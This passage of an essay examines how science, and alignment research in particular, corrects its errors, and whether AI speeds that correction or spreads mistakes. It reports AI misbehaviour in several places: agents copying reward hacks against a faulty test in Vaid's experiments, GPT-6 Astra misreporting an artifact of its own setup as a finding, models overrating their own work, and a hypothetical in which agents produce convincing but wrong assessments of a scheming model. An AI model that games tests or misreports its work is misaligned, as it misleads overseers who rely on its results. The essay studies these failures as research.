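Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2015), in *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research*, ran two-week markets on whether findings from leading psychology journals would replicate. Researchers completed 41 of the replications, and the market price was on the correct side of 50% for 29 of them (71%). Only 16 of the findings (39%) replicated, so predicting that all 41 would fail would have been right 61% of the time. Traders were too optimistic overall, since the average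 price implied a 55% chance of replication.

*Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled 103 findings from four such projects. The markets were right about replication for 73% of the findings, and surveys of similar researchers were right for 71%. Trading may therefore add little, and a journal or funder could get most of the benefit from a survey.

Prediction markets on replications produce forecasts in weeks, whereas a replication can take a year or more. The forecasts suggest that many specialists already doubt weak findings and that their doubts don't reach the literature. A low price could warn readers, but it isn't new evidence about the finding. A market also needs an event that settles the bets, and a claim about how a superintelligent system would behave has no such event until somebody builds the system.

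### When faster agreement leads to the wrong answer

Public cruxes and markets spread opinions quickly, which can be a disadvantage. The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied this using models in which researchers choose between two methods, share results with their neighbours in a network, and use whichever method looks better.

Suppose three doctors know that an old treatment works half the time. They don't know whether a new one works 60% or 40% of the time, but the true rate is 60%. Each doctor starts with odds of 2 to 1 that the new treatment is better. Each success multiplies those odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each failure divides them by 1.5. A doctor whose odds fall below even returns to the old treatment and learns nothing more about the new one.

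Each doctor tries the new treatment on five patients. The first has one success, the second two and the third three. If they keep their results to themselves, their odds are now about 0.6, 1.3 and 3. The first gives up, but the other two continue and will probably discover that the treatment works. If they share everything, they see six successes and nine failures, and all three have odds of

2 × 1.5⁶ / 1.5⁹ ≈ 0.6.

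All three give up, and no further evidence can correct them. The chance of all three giving up after the first round is about 9.5% if they share their results and less than 0.1% if they don't.

In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), Zollman found the same trade-off in larger simulated groups. Groups where everyone heard from everyone agreed soonest, but settled on the worse method more often than groups where each researcher heard from only a few others. Zollman's *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010) gives stomach ulcers as a real example. In 1954, a study of more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria in the stomach, and most researchers dropped the idea that bacteria caused ulcers. Marshall and Warren later revived it.

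Stubbornness also had a benefit in the 2010 paper. Researchers with strong initial opinions keep testing an unpopular method after others have abandoned it, which prevents a well-connected group from giving up on it too early. In a group that communicated poorly, stubbornness kept researchers divided for too long. Opponents who won't change their minds after one adversarial collaboration may therefore help their field, provided that they keep running experiments and publish the results.

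Later work found that the harm from communication depends heavily on the assumptions. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) showed that it appears mainly when the problem is hard, meaning that the methods differ only slightly, the experiments are small and there are few researchers. Otherwise, well-connected groups were about as reliable as poorly connected ones and much faster. *Robustness and Idealizations in Agent-Based Models of Scientific Interaction* (Frey and Šešelja, 2020) found that the advantage of poor communication largely disappeared when the simulated scientists were more realistic, for instance when they gave a method some time before dropping it.

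Alignment has some questions of each kind. When a benchmark can show a large difference between two training methods within a week, researchers have little reason to hold back results. The models are more worrying for questions where a few people have a little ambiguous evidence, especially if the same few funders pay for all the work. Even there, secrecy would be a poor remedy because it also hides mistakes. A field can share all its results and still pay someone to keep testing an idea that everyone else has dropped.

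### Acting before everyone agrees

A crux can shorten the detection lag by directing people to a test they would otherwise have put off. The acceptance lag is harder to shorten, as the consciousness theorists showed, but a company doesn't always need its experts to agree. If Maya and Tom's managers commit to the five-case limit before the experiment, a bad result delays the release even if Maya thinks of a new reason to ignore it.

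A public crux can help with a decision only if it is resolved before the decision is made. Most of the Forecasting Research Institute's cruxes run until 2030, well after OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher. For a decision in 2028, a question that would close 2% of the gap between the two sides next month is more useful than one that would close 5% of it in 2030. The managers also need a rule for unclear results, because people who already wanted the release will be inclined to read them as permission.

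## Does AI speed up correction or spread errors?

Red teams, commissioned reviews and adversarial collaborations all need skilled people with time to spare, and there are few such people. AI models can now do part of this work for less than a dollar a paper. But they also produce more research than people can check, and an AI model's mistakes may be harder to notice than a colleague's.

### Searching published papers for mistakes

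In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-5 to look for mistakes in 2,500 papers from three leading AI venues. The model listed objective mistakes in each paper, such as a wrong formula or a table that contradicts the text. A second pass with the same model removed likely false alarms. The final lists averaged 4.66 mistakes per paper, and only 19 papers had none. The average for NeurIPS conference papers rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. It also rose when the team looked only at the first ten pages of each paper, so longer appendices can't fully explain the increase.

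Each paper cost less than $0.50 to check, so the whole search cost at most about $1,250. The *ERROR* programme at the University of Bern pays roughly that much for a human review of one paper.

The researchers examined 316 of the reported mistakes by hand and confirmed 263, or 83%. Some false alarms came from the software that converted the papers to text, which in one case dropped a square root. The researchers also planted 90 errors in copies of their own papers, and the checker found 60% of them on average. *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which Liu and Shah planted one error in each of 13 computer science papers, and language models found seven of the errors. The two experiments used different errors, so they don't show how much the models had improved.

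Most of the mistakes were minor, but the researchers judged 86 of the 263 substantive. One was in a 2020 paper on optimal control that had been in print for about five years. A key step divided one probability distribution by another in a case where the ratio doesn't exist, and this invalidated three of the paper's four main theoretical results.

Someone still has to confirm each reported mistake. The search produced about 11,650 reports, or 4.66 per paper. Roughly 2,000 of them would be false alarms if the search's error rate in the sample held throughout. At ten minutes each, checking all the reports would take more than 1,900 hours, or about a year of full-time work.

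Bianchi and colleagues also told the checker to ignore choices of experimental design, so it would not flag the unfair comparisons that misled metric learning researchers for years or the weak baselines that made sparse autoencoders look useful. Researchers had to run better experiments to expose those problems.

### Rerunning the analysis

AI agents can increasingly run such experiments themselves. A benchmark called CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can install a paper's software, run it and analyse the output. According to *AI R&D Automation*, scores rose from 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025.

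The improvement matters because when an unreliable agent fails to reproduce a paper's results, the fault may be the agent's rather than the paper's. Suppose 10 papers in 100 report results that their own code doesn't produce. An agent that succeeds on 21.5% of the sound papers will fail on about 71 of those 90, as well as on the 10 bad ones, so a failure barely raises the chance that a paper is bad. An agent that succeeds on 95.5% will fail on only about four sound papers. Most of its roughly 14 failures will be real problems, and a person could reasonably check them all.

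Agents can't rerun an analysis if researchers haven't shared the data, though, and SCORE's researchers couldn't get the data behind most of the social science papers they tried. AI research is often easier to rerun because many models and datasets are public. Agents could also improve other people's old methods, which metric learning researchers had little reason to do.

### Proofs that a computer checks

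Mathematics offers the strongest check on errors. After Andrew Wiles announced the first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, a reviewer took about two months to find a serious gap, and Wiles took another year to repair it. Linford's *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 built a machine-checkable proof of the theorem in 30 hours in November 2026. A computer check would reject a proof with a gap like the one in Wiles's first version, or with a sign error like the one that made OpenAI withdraw three manuscripts.

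People still have to confirm that the formal statement is the one they wanted. For Fermat's theorem this is easy, because the statement is short and mathematicians agree on what it means. Suppose a company wants a proof that its next model will never deceive anyone. Somebody has to define deception, perhaps as asserting a sentence that the model rates as probably false. A model could never do this and still mislead people by leaving out an important fact.

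A theorem can also be true only because nothing meets its conditions. For example, if it covers every model that meets two conditions, and no model can meet both, the computer will accept any conclusion about such models. Formal proof therefore removes errors of reasoning, but people still have to find any errors in the definitions and assumptions.

### Why automated alignment research could mislead people

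Choosing the right definition is an example of what Bowkis and colleagues call a fuzzy task, meaning one with no clear criteria for success. They contrast this with crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing code for an experiment, where experts can reliably agree on whether an answer is right. Their argument assumes that the AI agents doing the research are not trying to sabotage it:

1. A company uses AI agents to estimate how likely its next model is to be scheming.
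2. Part of this work is judging what tests on weaker models imply about the new one, a fuzzy task on which people are systematically wrong.
3. The agents learn these tasks from human ratings, so they learn to produce work that people approve of, whether or not it is correct.
4. Mistakes that people easily notice become rare, and those that remain are mostly ones that people miss.
5. The company reads a convincing assessment, concludes that the model is safe and deploys it.

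Making fewer errors might not help if more of them are hard to spot. Suppose a human team makes 100 errors, half of them easy to spot. If reviewers catch 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, 50 errors survive. Now suppose AI agents make only 60 errors, but just five are easy to spot. After the same review, 50 errors again survive in the final assessment, even though the agents look much more reliable.

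Agents may also make mistakes that no reviewer thinks to look for. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py". If the model under test can see the file name, it may behave well only because it recognises the test. A human researcher would be unlikely to make this mistake, so a reviewer might never check the file names.

The research group Epoch AI found a real mistake of a similar kind when it tried AI models on its own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A reader who saw only the conclusion might not have realized that the limit had caused the failures.

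Epoch AI repeated the exercise with newer models in November. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Graded by hand, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. The models also rated their own output above better work by people, which is a concern if they are used as reviewers. The tests covered one organisation's work, and models are improving quickly. Fable 5.1 averaged 65% a few weeks earlier.

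### How ten results can be worth fewer than two

Even if every paper is sound on its own terms, people can draw the wrong conclusion from them as a group. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers by AI agents, each with evidence that the next model isn't scheming. All ten may rely on the same assumption about how models behave, such as the theory that a model acts out a character selected by its training. If that assumption is wrong, all ten papers could be wrong.

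Suppose that before anyone reads the papers, there is a 20% chance that the model is scheming, which is odds of 1 to 4. A safe model always gets a good result, but each paper also has a 20% chance of giving a good result to a scheming model. If the papers err independently, ten good results reduce the odds to

(1/4) × 0.2¹⁰ ≈ 1 in 39 million.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is false, in which case all ten papers miss the scheming. If the theory is true, each paper misses it with probability 1/9. Each paper taken alone is exactly as reliable as before, since 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.2. But the chance that all ten miss the scheming is now

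0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)¹⁰ ≈ 0.1,

so ten good results reduce the odds only to 1 in 40, which is a 2.4% chance that the model is scheming. The first paper alone would have reduced it to 4.8%. The ten papers together are worth about 1.4 independent ones.

An eleventh paper that didn't use the theory, but had the same 20% error rate, would lower the chance to 0.5%. It would divide the odds by five, whereas the second to tenth papers together only halved them.

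The same reasoning applies to checkers, since three runs of one model may keep missing the same errors.

People can adjust for a shared assumption only if they know about it. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI research to have more hidden connections than human research, because many agents are copies of one model with the same training. A company could use models from several developers, but those models may have learned from much of the same text. Human alignment researchers also share assumptions, funders and sometimes homes, and nobody has measured which group's errors overlap more. Bowkis and colleagues propose an experiment that would help, in which one team prompts an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers and another team tries to find them with AI assistance.

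### Work that people can judge

Carlsmith is more hopeful about the large part of alignment research that he thinks resembles ordinary science. In his 2025 essay on automating alignment research, he classifies research by how people can evaluate it, regardless of how much insight it takes to produce. Relativity required a great conceptual leap, but physicists could test its predictions, so for this purpose it counts as ordinary science. Companies will want AI that does good biology and physics, so they will have to learn to evaluate such work, and alignment researchers can use the same methods.

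He worries more about conceptual questions, which neither experiments nor formal proofs can settle. But he is cautiously optimistic that people can build AI that matches the best human alignment researchers without first answering many of these questions. He disagrees with Bowkis and colleagues largely about the last step, deciding what all the experiments imply about a more capable model. They think this judgement remains fuzzy even when each experiment is sound.

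One reader of Carlsmith's essay objected that a person can usually check an AI reviewer's claim that a paper is missing something, but has no easy way to confirm that nothing is missing. A clean report lowers the chance of an error without ruling it out. If a paper has a 30% chance of containing a substantive error, and the reviewer catches 60% of such errors and never raises a false alarm, a clean report lowers that chance to about 15%.

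Carlsmith replied that people face much the same problem when they ask AI for better model designs, so the problem gives little reason to think alignment is especially hard to automate. But he thinks it very possible that research on making AI more capable is inherently easier to automate. In that case, the decision deadline could arrive before AI is much help with alignment.

### Catching a cheat without stopping it

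AI agents often work in teams and reuse one another's code, so one agent's bad method can spread to many others. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with 20,111 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems with a faulty test that correct code always failed. They could submit correct code anyway or report the fault, but were instructed not to write code just to pass the faulty test.

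Seven percent of the agents that worked alone cheated. When a shared record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work.

Detecting the cheat did not stop it from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. In another, a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance reduced copying only from 96% to 68%. Agents could still see from a rejected cheat how to pass the test. This resembles the non-Markovian errors that Agley and colleagues describe, which make later errors more likely.

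Warnings from honest agents worked better. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But when the record already showed the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see six neighbours' code. Cheating rose to 30% within a few rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, and to 12% when they posted warnings.

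The effect depends heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time if they continued the same conversation. If a new agent took over with only written notes, the rate fell to 39%, not far above the 32% for agents that had never seen a cheat. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat, so we don't know how often this happens in real research. An agent might also treat an honest mistake differently from a method its instructions forbid.

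These results suggest that a company running automated research should remove a rejected method from the record its agents read, and keep a copy for people to study. Labelling the method as rejected is less effective.

### More hypotheses than tests

People who use AI also have more to check. Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech surveyed 637 American and British scientists about how AI had changed their work (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026, *AI in Science*). On average, they said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. The scientists also reported spending substantial time verifying what AI produced.

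The backlog of untested hypotheses can grow even when scientists test more. Suppose a laboratory used to form ten hypotheses a year and test eight, and with AI it forms twenty and tests twelve. It tests 50% more than before, but its backlog grows by eight a year instead of two. This does little harm if everyone treats the untested hypotheses as guesses. The danger is that people will start to rely on them before anyone has tested them.

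*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) gives some idea of how often scientists question ChatGPT's answers. It analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists followed up on the output after about a third of their requests, and more often when the request needed more expertise. They may have checked many of the other answers outside the chat, or not needed to, and the messages can't show how many mistakes got through. All three researchers are affiliated with OpenAI.

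### Repetition that passes for agreement

An unchecked claim can also look well established because many sources repeat it. Hu, who works on research integrity at the publisher Taylor & Francis, calls this "synthetic consensus". It arises when people reuse a claim without checking the evidence, the claim appears in many kinds of source, and each new appearance makes it look more credible.

One of his examples is a fraudulent trial of omega-3 supplements for patients with a chronic lung disease, which the journal retracted in 2008. Eleven years later, more than 100 papers, reviews, textbooks and other works cited it favourably, and almost none mentioned the retraction. A language model trained on those works might present the result as settled. Someone might then cite the model's summary in a new review, and a later model would learn from that review, so the number of sources would grow without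 any new evidence.

Hu gives good evidence that retracted findings persist and that paper mills, which produce fake studies for sale, are growing. But he doesn't give a measured case in which AI turned a false claim into an accepted one. The gardening and obesity reviews show how widely a claim can be repeated when each review simply cites an earlier one.

AI could also break such a chain, because a model could check the sources behind every review a journal receives. A model that checked a database of retractions before answering could warn all its users on the day a journal retracts a paper. Hu, who is involved in two efforts to get corrections into AI models, says the databases exist but the models mostly don't receive the corrections.

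Even a perfect connection to those databases would miss errors that a field abandons without a retraction, such as the wrong chromosome count. If alignment researchers quietly give up a belief, models trained on the old papers may keep repeating it, and so may agents that use those models to plan new experiments.

### Which lags AI shortens, and which it may lengthen

AI shortens the detection lag most for errors visible in a paper, its code or its proof. It helps much less when the evidence takes years to appear, because speeding up the rest of the work doesn't shorten the wait. The lag could get longer when AI authors and AI reviewers make the same errors, because each review that misses them gives people less reason to look again.

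There is less evidence about the acceptance lag. A computer-checked proof or a successful rerun leaves a sceptic little to dispute, so specialists should accept those corrections sooner. AI may not shorten disputes over what an experiment implies about a future model, because both sides can use it to produce new objections faster than anyone can answer them.

AI currently seems more likely to lengthen the spread lag than any of the others. Models can repeat a claim long after specialists have dropped it, and Vaid's agents went on copying cheats that a reviewer had already rejected. This is also the lag that companies could do most to shorten, by giving their models up-to-date corrections and removing discredited methods from the records that agents share.

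Even if AI shortens the total lag, more uncorrected errors may be in circulation at any time if AI also increases the number of new ones. In the simple model of correction used earlier, four new errors a year and a median lag of one year leave about 5.8 errors uncorrected in the long run. If AI tripled the number of new errors to 12 a year and halved the median lag to six months, about 8.7 would be uncorrected. The field would have to cut the median lag to four months to get back to 5.8.
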